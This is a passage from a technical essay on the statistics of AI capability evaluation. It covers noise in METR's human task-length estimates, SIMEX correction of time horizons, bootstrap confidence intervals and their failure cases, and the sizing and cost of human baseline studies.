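If nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. This happens when METR didn't ask anyone to attempt the task, when nobody chose to, or when everyone who tried failed. For some tasks, METR instead uses the time someone took while testing the task for faults, as it did with the HCAST contributor's playtester. In its January 2026 update, METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks, and for half of them it changed the task's definition too.

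One fast person can decide whether a task gets a measured time or an estimate. In the earlier invented example with an eight-hour limit, 19% of people could finish a task whose true median was 16 hours. If five people attempt that task, there is a 35% chance that none finishes. A researcher then has to estimate the length, and might correctly say 16 hours. If anyone finishes, the rating comes from the finishers alone and will be around five hours. Two equally hard tasks can therefore get ratings that differ by a factor of three.

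### How far off the ratings are

In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR treats each rating as the true length multiplied by a random error:

rating = true length × e^ε

Here ε follows a bell curve centred on zero. The "true length" is the geometric mean of the times a very large number of successful baseliners would take. METR puts the standard deviation of ε, the log spread, at 0.78 for a single successful attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. On a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length. METR rounds this to three, and the corresponding factor for estimates to four.

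Averaging *n* attempts with a geometric mean divides the log spread by √*n*:

| Basis of the rating | Log spread | 80% of ratings fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Three successful attempts | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Five successful attempts | 0.35 | 1.6 |

For a task that actually takes ten hours, 80% of estimates would fall between about 2.6 and 38 hours, and 80% of three-person averages between 5.6 and 18 hours. Spending the million dollars in the LessWrong example would reduce the typical error from a factor of about four to two, provided both people finish every task.

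METR calculated the 0.78 from how much completion times differed on tasks that several baseliners had finished. For the 1.05, it compared estimates made beforehand with the times of successful human attempts, which it treated as the truth. Both figures may be too low for the tasks that matter most. The first calculation leaves out people who ran out of time or gave up, which makes human times look more alike than they are. If a time limit falls at the median, for example, the log spread among finishers is only 60% of the spread in the whole group. The second calculation covers only tasks that someone has finished, although METR needs estimates mostly for those that nobody has. The length of a 20-hour task that everyone has failed is probably harder to estimate than that of a two-hour task.

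METR also ignores the estimate once a baseliner has finished the task. If the errors in the estimate and the measured time are independent, an evaluator would do better to average the logarithms of the two, with a weight of 64% on a single measured time and 36% on the estimate. This would reduce the log spread from 0.78 to 0.63, and the factor in the table from 2.7 to 2.2, without any further measurements.

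### Why the longest ratings tend to be too long

Suppose researchers estimate the lengths of 25 tasks, 20 that truly take 8 hours and 5 that truly take 32. If 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and errors in both directions are equally common, one estimate in ten will be more than four times too long. About two of the 8-hour tasks will then be rated above 32 hours, along with two or three of the 32-hour tasks, so nearly half of the tasks rated above 32 hours will really take 8. This happens even though the individual estimates are unbiased, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimated.

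The size of the exaggeration depends on the error in the ratings and on how much the true lengths vary. If the logarithms of the true lengths follow a bell curve with median *m* and standard deviation τ, and a rating *r* has a log spread of *s*, the typical true length behind the rating is

m × (r/m)^k, where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

In a hypothetical suite with a median task length of one hour and a τ of 1.5, a task rated at 16 hours typically has a true length of 6.4 hours if the rating is an estimate, 8.9 hours if it comes from one successful attempt, and 12.7 hours if it comes from three. METR's longest ratings are mostly estimates, so they are the most likely to be too high.

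If a six-hour task is wrongly rated at 16 hours, an agent that completes it gets credit for a 16-hour task. This inflates the 50% time horizons of the strongest agents. Weaker agents have 50% time horizons in the middle of the suite, with many tasks on either side, so random errors in task length largely cancel out. The same errors lower the 80% time horizon, which depends on how reliably an agent completes fairly short tasks. Some tasks rated as short are actually long, and even a reliable agent often fails those. Random errors therefore make an agent's success curve look flatter than it is.

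### Simulating more noise to remove it

To estimate the size of this effect, METR used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because the errors in the ratings can't be removed, the method adds more error and measures how the estimate changes. If doubling the error lengthens an agent's time horizon, removing the original error should shorten it.

METR multiplied the ratings by further random errors of the same kind. The amount added is λ, where λ = 1 means as much extra variance as METR thinks the ratings already contain: 0.78²/*n* for a task with *n* successful attempts and 1.05² for an estimate. The tasks that take only seconds kept their original ratings. For each value of λ, METR created 200 altered copies of the data and recalculated the time horizons. It then fitted the trend

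time horizon with added noise / original time horizon = e^(βλ)

The original data are at λ = 0, so data with no noise would be at λ = −1. Putting −1 into the formula gives a corrected time horizon of e^(−β) times the original.

The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Its 80% time horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 50% time horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The reduction for Opus 4.6 implies a β of about 0.45, meaning that doubling the noise lengthened its time horizon by about 57% on average. With λ = 1, the 95% range across the altered copies ran from no change to a 150% increase.

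The corrected figure also depends on METR's measurement of the noise. Under the fitted formula, the corrected time horizon would be about nine and a half hours if the real variance were half the value METR assumed, and about six hours if it were one and a half times that value. SIMEX also assumes that errors on different tasks are independent, but one researcher could easily misjudge a whole family of similar tasks in the same direction. METR says it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the strongest models.

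Repeating the correction with other success curves gives the result some support. One alternative uses the same slope for every agent, so random errors can't flatten one agent's curve separately. It starts with a lower time horizon for Opus 4.6, which the correction reduces by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Of the curves METR tested, this one also predicted results most accurately on task families left out of the fit. All four curves for which the correction worked gave corrected time horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. If random error in the ratings is the only problem, this suggests that about 7 or 8 hours is a better guess for Opus 4.6 than 12 hours.

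METR also tried a simpler check, lowering every rating above eight hours to eight. This reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% time horizons. Some models still had a 50% time horizon above eight hours, so a few wildly exaggerated ratings can't explain their results. However, the cap doesn't correct a six-hour rating for a two-hour task, and it counts a task that really takes 20 hours as eight.

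Researchers can also use the agents' results to identify suspicious ratings. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory to compare each task's difficulty for AI with its human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks with longer human times were barely harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Misjudging a task's length therefore matters little between 2 and 30 minutes but a great deal for tasks lasting hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks. If weak models regularly complete a task with a 20-hour estimate, METR should probably check the estimate. But METR can't use AI results to determine how long a person would take, since some tasks that take people a long time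 really are easy for AI.

### Two biases in opposite directions

METR drops failed human attempts, which makes time horizons too short, and SIMEX doesn't correct for this. Random error, by contrast, makes the longest time horizons too long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28–47%. Applying that increase to the SIMEX result for Opus 4.6 gives roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to the original 12. But METR's range for the noise correction is wide, and the same calculation could give anything from 6 to 18 hours. The calculation is also rough because both corrections use the same ratings and their effects may not simply multiply.

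The balance also depends on how researchers estimate the lengths of long tasks that have no successful times. Dropping failures doesn't bias the estimate if a researcher judges how long a typical person would need, but it does if the researcher relies on the times of people who finished similar tasks. METR doesn't explain which of these its researchers try to estimate.

Random errors in human times affect time horizons much less than systematic errors do. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals of time horizons by only 14%, because random errors partly cancel out across many tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

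An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, its time estimates for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and progress would look slower than it is.

METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, even before accounting for error in the task lengths. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times. The corrected figures all lie inside that interval, so the noise in task lengths changes the best guess more than it changes what we can rule out.

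### Developers' estimates as a yardstick

AI companies also use estimated human times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

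Anthropic doesn't explain in the essay how it obtained the human figure. It doesn't mention how many people tried, how long each took or whether anyone failed, so the figure could be a measurement or an informed guess. If it is a guess with the same error as METR's estimates, a factor of 3.8 in each direction, the range should be much wider than four to eight hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 5.7 hours, so the range would be 1.5 to 22 hours.

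This uncertainty matters for Opus 4, whose threefold speed-up was close to the human figure. After eight hours, someone who needs 22 hours to reach a fourfold speed-up might be behind Opus 4, while someone who needs 90 minutes would be well ahead. The uncertainty matters much less for Mythos Preview, because its 52-fold speed-up would be far ahead even if a good engineer could reach tenfold in a day. Anthropic's description of Claude as "superhuman" at this kind of optimisation is therefore plausible for this task and a budget of one working day, although a serious comparison would still need some people to try the task.

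We can't tell from the figures how long a person would need to reach a 52-fold speed-up. If every doubling of speed took the same time, a person who needs four to eight hours for two doublings would need 11 to 23 hours for the 5.7 doublings in a 52-fold speed-up. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, they would need 68 to 136 hours. Both assumptions are invented, and most people might never get there. Anthropic also warns against anchoring on the multiple, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. It considers comparisons between models, or with a person on the same task, more informative.

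The same essay gives a much larger estimate for over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which greatly reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At about 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten hours per fix. If several people could have divided up the fixes, the work counts as many ten-hour tasks in METR's sense, rather than one four-year task.

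OpenAI reports success rates for ranges of estimated task length. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated at two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated at four to eight hours. If OpenAI's estimates are as noisy as METR's, and tasks of all lengths are about equally common on a logarithmic scale, only around a quarter of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range would actually take a person four to eight hours. The improvement over time is more reliable than the success rate at any particular length, as long as OpenAI still estimates lengths the same way. That could be hard to guarantee, because researchers who now hand most of their coding to agents may gradually lose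 their sense of how long it takes by hand.

Anyone estimating a task's length also has to decide whose time to estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools. Extrapolations based on METR's measurements give a length 33 times greater. Naam notes that METR's times describe a generally skilled programmer and that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own specialists, the difference in speed could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of more than three. Naam attributes the gap mainly to the messiness of real work, but without measured human times for OpenAI's tasks, we can't tell how much of it comes from the estimates.

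## How are confidence intervals computed, and when do they fail?

METR computed its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with the bootstrap, a resampling method that works for almost any calculation, including a fitted curve, and needs no formula for the error. But small sets of human attempts often violate its assumptions.

### One task

To get an interval for people's average score on a single task, an evaluator can:

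1. Draw as many attempts as the data contain, at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Calculate the mean of the drawn scores.
3. Do this many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the means and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% percentile interval.

The five invented engineers had speed-ups of 8, 12, 15, 21 and 44, with a mean of 20. One draw might be 12, 12, 21, 8 and 15, which has a mean of 13.6. Another might be 44, 15, 44, 8 and 21, with a mean of 26.4. Over all 3,125 possible draws, the 95% interval runs from 11 to 32.

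The textbook formula gave 2 to 38 for the same data. The bootstrap interval has a more sensible shape because it extends further above the mean than below it, but it is too narrow. Five scores always lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for this. It also doesn't account for how inaccurate an estimate of the spread from five scores can be. Even if scores followed a bell curve, a bootstrap interval from five attempts would contain the true mean only about 85% of the time.

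Resampling assumes that the attempts are independent and that the sample resembles the population. If one engineer in twenty can reach a 200-fold speed-up, a group of five will include no such engineer 77% of the time, and resampling that group can't produce one. If two baseliners share notes, their attempts aren't independent and contain less information than two separate attempts would.

If all five baseliners succeed on a pass-or-fail task, every bootstrap resample also has five successes, so the interval for the success rate runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, gives a more believable 57% to 100%.

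Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for computing confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated sets of pass-or-fail results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals and the usual large-sample intervals, which add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, both missed the true success rate too often. (A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have if the study were repeated many times.) Even with 100 questions, the large-sample formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did much better, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every success rate as equally likely. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from that same flat distribution. When the researchers changed the distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did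 no worse than the large-sample formula.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the large-sample formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. His advice is for evaluations with many questions, so it conflicts less with the simulations than it seems to. He also makes an exception for complicated calculations, and a time horizon is one of those.

Neither paper covers five continuous scores. For the engineers, one reasonable choice is to take logarithms of the speed-ups and use the textbook formula for small samples. This gives a geometric mean of 16.8 with an interval from 7.6 to 37, assuming speed-ups are roughly log-normal.

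### People against an agent

Comparing people with an agent over many tasks takes a few more steps:

1. Draw tasks with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. For each drawn task, draw with replacement from its human attempts and, separately, from the agent's attempts.
3. Subtract the agent's mean score from the people's mean score on each drawn task, and average these differences.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the averages.

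The human and agent results for a task stay together because a hard task usually lowers both. In this invented example, people do better on every task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Agent | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

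Bootstrap resampling of the six tasks gives an interval of about 0.4 to 1.0 for the people and 0.3 to 0.8 for the agent. Most of the width comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which affect both sides, so the data can separate the two even though their intervals overlap. The interval for the difference is 0.08 to 0.18, which excludes zero. The small-sample textbook formula gives a wider interval, 0.06 to 0.21, which also excludes zero.

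Checking whether the two intervals overlap would be too strict a test even if the scores were independent. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the interval for the difference already excludes zero at 2.8. Another common shortcut, checking whether the agent's score lies outside the people's interval, is too lenient. It requires a gap of only 2.0 standard errors because it treats the agent's score as exact.

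Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores across tasks. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, which doesn't match his formula.) Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between AI models across their tasks. At that level, pairing makes the interval for a difference between two models about half as wide. People and agents probably find different tasks hard more often than two models do, so an evaluator should expect a smaller gain.

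In January 2026, METR reported testing five models on the same tasks with both Vivaria, its own software for running agents, and Inspect, the widely used alternative it was moving to. o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with Inspect (39 to 150). GPT-4o's intervals also overlapped heavily. Yet both models did significantly better with Vivaria when METR compared scores task by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a larger gap in time horizon, 122 minutes against 164, but no significant difference in its task scores.

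### METR's three levels

To bootstrap a time horizon, METR draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then the agent's attempts at each drawn task. For each sample, METR recalculates the task weights and refits the success curve. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 samples.

Drawing families first accounts for the correlation between similar tasks, such as the crosswords in HCAST. Drawing single tasks from the whole suite would ignore this correlation and make the interval too narrow. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times larger when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. The three-level method probably makes the interval slightly too wide, because drawing whole families already captures the random variation in their tasks and attempts, and drawing those again counts some of it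 twice.

The resulting interval describes how much the time horizon could change with an entirely new set of tasks, which is much more than it would change if METR reran the same agent on the same tasks. According to METR, the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty and often changes a time horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

A few tasks can have a large effect on the time horizons estimated for the strongest agents. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and leaving those out reduces Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of the five RE-Bench tasks in the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is noise from having so few tasks.

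The interval also applies to a new set of tasks only if they resemble the old ones, and METR doesn't draw its tasks at random from a defined population. Its January 2026 update provides a partial check. Most of the new time horizons fell within the old intervals, but the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. Even one such miss is surprising, because the new suite kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, though METR revised some of them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a change that resampling the old tasks could not have predicted.

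Resampling also cannot add tasks longer than those already in the suite. METR's suite has no tasks above 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 comes from extending fitted curves beyond the data. Some resamples happen to contain few long tasks that the agent fails, and the fitted curve then falls very slowly as task length increases.

### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap treats the human task lengths as fixed, so the interval leaves out the error in them, which is typically a factor of two to four for a single task. Redrawing the human completion times as well would include some of this error, but it would help least for the least reliable task lengths. If two people finished a task, redrawing their times captures half of the true variance on average. If only one person finished it, every redraw returns the same time and adds no uncertainty. If the task length is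 a researcher's estimate, there are no completion times to redraw.

An evaluator can instead multiply each task length by a random factor. Kwa and colleagues did this in their 2025 forecast of when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, choosing the factors from the observed spread of human times. They also varied the tasks, attempts, models and weights. Assuming the 2019–2025 trend continued, their 80% interval for the date was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. Progress since 2024 has been faster than that trend. The random factors were independent from task to task, so this method didn't account for an error that makes all long tasks look too short.

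Errors that affect every model equally matter less for estimating a trend than for estimating a single model's time horizon. Suppose an older model has a time horizon of one hour and a newer one, released a year later, has four hours. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, the measured values might be two hours and eight. Both are twice the true value, but the newer model's time horizon is still four times as long, so the doubling time is still six months. This is why Kwa and colleagues could estimate the doubling time fairly precisely, at 207 days with an interval of 166 to 240, while the intervals for single models were much wider.

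The errors cancel only if they affect old and new models by the same factor. If only the long tasks are unusually easy, recent progress will look faster than it is, whereas the eight-hour limit makes it look slower. Errors shared by recent models can therefore distort the recent trend even when they hardly affect comparisons between those models.

The published intervals are also a poor basis for comparing two models, because METR bootstraps each model separately. To get an interval for the ratio of two time horizons, an evaluator should draw one set of tasks, fit both models' curves to it and record the ratio, then repeat with new draws.

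### The best of a few attempts

The bootstrap works badly for a human baseline that uses the best of three attempts when only three people have tried the task. Suppose they scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 (invented figures). The bootstrap draws three scores with replacement, which can happen in 27 equally likely ways. The best drawn score is 0.9 in 19 of them, 0.5 in seven and 0.3 in one, so it never exceeds 0.9.

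The single draw of three 0.3s makes up 3.7% of the total, more than the 2.5% that the percentile method cuts off, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest score, 0.3, to the highest, 0.9. Any three different scores would also give an interval from the lowest to the highest. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best-of-3 lies above the best observed score about half of the time, so the 95% interval contains it in only 48% of studies.

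Bickel and Freedman (1981), in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, proved that the bootstrap becomes accurate for many statistics as samples grow, and gave counter-examples for which it does not. The maximum of a sample is a standard case of failure, and more data don't fix it. With n attempts, the chance that a resample contains the observed best is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^n

The chance that a bootstrap resample has the same best score as the original sample is 70% for three attempts and 65% for ten. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves that this chance approaches 63% as the number of attempts grows. When scores are on a continuous scale, a new group of people would almost never have exactly the same best score as the old one, so the bootstrap fails for the highest score in the whole sample. It works reasonably well for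 estimating best-of-3 from 200 attempts, because many high scores contribute to the estimate.

One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which repeatedly draws m attempts from the n in the data, with m smaller than n. With 100 attempts and draws of ten, a draw includes the top score only about 10% of the time. The gaps between the best drawn score and the observed best then indicate roughly how far the observed best lies below the highest possible score. Because the real sample is larger than the draws, the evaluator has to scale these gaps down, which requires knowing how fast they shrink as samples grow. Bickel, Götze and van Zwet report that the method has worked in all known realistic cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails, provided m/n approaches zero as n grows, but that it is less precise where the ordinary bootstrap works. *moonboot* (2024) describes free software for the method and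 uses the maximum as a test case. The method helps little with three attempts, because smaller draws can contain only one or two.

The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution. If the three scores come from a normal distribution, the expected best-of-3 is the mean plus 0.85 standard deviations, which gives an estimate of 0.83. The exact 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.5, which is wide because three scores are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. They are also too few to check whether the distribution is normal, and an upper limit of 2.5 would be impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Still, this interval reflects the uncertainty from three attempts better than 0.3 to 0.9 does.

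### When the same people attempt several tasks

Baseliners often attempt more than one task. In PaperBench, eight people made twelve attempts at four papers. A strong participant scores higher on every paper they attempt, and everyone who attempts an easy paper scores higher on it. Statisticians call people and tasks in such data "crossed" because neither is nested within the other.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, writes each result as an overall mean plus a person effect, a task effect and a remainder. (His own examples are customers and films.) If these have variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E², the mean of N attempts has variance

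(ν_A × σ_A² + ν_B × σ_B² + σ_E²) / N

When everyone makes the same number of attempts, ν_A is the number of attempts per person and ν_B is the number per task. A bootstrap that resamples individual attempts behaves almost as if both were 1. In Netflix's film ratings, where ν_A is about 646 and ν_B is about 56,200, this bootstrap would greatly understate the uncertainty in the average rating.

The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples people and tasks separately. The evaluator arranges the attempts in a table with a row for each person and a column for each task, draws rows and columns with replacement, and keeps the attempts where the drawn rows and columns meet. If a draw includes one person twice and one task three times, that person's attempt at that task counts six times. Combinations that nobody attempted stay empty.

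In an invented study, eight people each attempt the same ten tasks. The standard deviations are 0.2 for people, 0.3 for tasks and 0.2 for the remainder. On average, the methods give these standard errors for the mean score:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 0.044 |
| Tasks only | 0.092 |
| People and tasks | 0.117 |
| True value | 0.120 |

Resampling only attempts treats 80 attempts by eight people as if they came from 80 people, which makes the interval little more than a third as wide as it should be. Resampling only tasks keeps the same eight people in every sample, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the result depends on who was recruited.

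Owen cites a 2000 proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed data, even in a complete table. The pigeonhole method usually makes intervals slightly too wide in large tables. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate for means and many other statistics as the numbers of rows and columns grow.

The excess width can be larger when people are specialists. If a graphics expert excels at graphics tasks and a security expert at security tasks, but their averages are similar, most of the variation is in the remainder. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) shows that when only this remainder varies, the estimated variance is about three times too high, so the interval is about 1.7 times too wide. The paper also extends the method to more than two crossed groups, so an evaluator could also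 redraw graders.

Small studies also leave gaps in the resampled tables. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), which describes the method for experiments with participants and test items, notes that a resample may contain no data for some combinations. If three of PaperBench's eight participants attempted a given paper, a resample of eight people has a 2% chance of including none of them. The evaluator must then drop that paper from the resample, which changes the mix of tasks.

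To compare people with an agent, the evaluator should use the same drawn tasks for both sides, redraw people on the human side, and redraw the agent's attempts within each task. Using the same tasks removes much of the variation due to task difficulty but none of that due to people's skill. In the invented study, suppose task difficulty affects the agent's scores exactly as it affects people's, and the agent's scores have no random error. The task effects then cancel, and the true standard error of the difference is 0.074. Redrawing only tasks would give about 0.021, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from which eight people took part.

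## How many people and tasks are needed, and what should be reported?

An evaluator can predict a study's standard error before hiring anyone, using rough estimates of how much results vary, perhaps from a pilot. The prediction shows whether to spend the money on more people or more tasks.

Suppose a study has T tasks, each with n_H human attempts by different people and n_A attempts by an agent. The evaluator subtracts the people's mean score from the agent's on each task, then averages these differences over all tasks. If the tasks are unrelated, the variance of that average is

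σ_D²/T + σ_H²/(T × n_H) + σ_A²/(T × n_A)

The task spread, σ_D, is how much the true difference between the agent and people varies from one task to another. It comes from tasks that suit one side more than the other, not from difficulty that both sides share. The human spread, σ_H, is how much scores vary between people on the same task, and σ_A is how much the agent's scores vary between runs. Miller derived the same formula for comparing two AI models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation between questions "data variance" and variation between repeated answers "prediction variance".

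In an invented study with seven tasks, three human attempts and eight agent attempts per task, and spreads of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in normalised score, the variance is

0.16/7 + 0.09/21 + 0.01/56 = 0.0273

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.165. Doubling the human attempts on each task lowers it to 0.159, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 0.117, and both require 42 human attempts instead of 21. Adding tasks helps much more because the spread across tasks accounts for 84% of the variance, and extra attempts at the same tasks don't reduce that part. Even an unlimited number of people attempting the same tasks would only lower the standard error to 0.152.

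With a standard error of 0.165, the true difference must be about 0.46 (2.8 standard errors) to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly half the distance from the starting solution to the reference solution. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 38 tasks and 114 human attempts. At eight hours each, the attempts would take 912 hours and cost roughly $46,000 to $91,000 at METR's base rates.

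Adding tasks can substantially reduce the uncertainty in a time horizon estimate. When METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Neither limit accounts for errors in the human times.

### When more people help more

The task spread matters only if the tasks represent a wider range of work. If a company wants to know only whether an agent can take over seven recurring jobs, the first term drops out of the formula, which leaves a standard error of 0.067. Doubling the human attempts reduces it to 0.048, and adding other tasks would not help.

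Adding people is also a better choice than adding tasks when human spread is much larger than task spread. With a task spread of 0.1 and a human spread of 0.6, the standard error is 0.137. Doubling the human attempts reduces it to 0.101. Doubling the tasks reduces it slightly more, to 0.097, but requires the extra work of building new tasks.

Pass-or-fail scoring makes repeats more valuable, because a single pass or failure is weak evidence of the chance of success. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions of widely varying difficulty. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. By his formula, further repeats could not bring it below about 6.6.

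The formula assumes that every human attempt comes from a different person. Suppose that seven people make three attempts each in the original study, and that the human spread of 0.3 combines a spread of 0.2 from skill with one of 0.22 from luck. The standard error rises from 0.165 to 0.176. Doubling the tasks while keeping the same seven people lowers it only to 0.136, compared with 0.117 if every attempt came from a different person. The same problem affects human ratings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

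### The cost in expert hours

If building and testing a task takes c hours and a human attempt takes h hours, a study costs about

T × (c + n_H × h)

hours of expert work. Agent attempts are cheap by comparison. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost. At that rate, eight agent attempts cost about a quarter as much as one human attempt.

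The table uses the original spreads of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, with eight hours per human attempt and an invented 40 hours to build a task:

| Tasks | Human attempts per task | Hours of attempts | Hours including building | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 168 | 1,008 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 1 | 72 | 432 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 2 | 128 | 448 | 0.161 |
| 7 | 3 | 168 | 448 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 9 | 288 | 448 | 0.207 |
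| 3 | 7 | 168 | 288 | 0.241 |

If the tasks already exist, the evaluator only has to budget hours for attempts. Spreading 168 hours of attempts over 21 tasks gives a standard error of 0.109, compared with 0.241 for three tasks. If the evaluator also has to build the tasks, the best use of 448 hours is two attempts at each of eight tasks. One or three attempts per task is nearly as good, but nine attempts at each of four tasks is clearly worse.

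When the agent's spread is small, the most economical number of human attempts per task is approximately

n_H = (σ_H / σ_D) × √(c/h)

This gives 1.7 for the table and would give 13 for the study with a human spread of 0.6 and a task spread of 0.1. One attempt per task is risky even when the formula recommends it. If that attempt fails, the task has no measured completion time, and even if it succeeds, the evaluator can't tell how much people differ.

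Studies of human ratings mostly favor rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that more items were better for a metric that counts wins, while more responses per item were better for mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between two values. The best choice for long-task baselines may similarly depend on what is being estimated. Estimating an average difference over the whole suite requires many tasks, whereas estimating a success threshold or completion time for a particular task requires several people to attempt it.

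### Better, no worse, or no difference detected

Suppose an evaluator has a 95% confidence interval for the agent's average score minus the people's. Different claims require different things of it:

| Claim | Requirement | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is better | The whole interval is above 0 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| The agent is no worse by a margin of 0.2 | The whole interval is above −0.2 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
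| The study detected no difference | The interval includes 0 | −0.32 to 0.32 |

Statisticians call an agent non-inferior to people if it is not worse than them by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, an interval from −0.15 to −0.02 for the difference (agent minus human) would show that the agent is non-inferior, even though it is worse than people.

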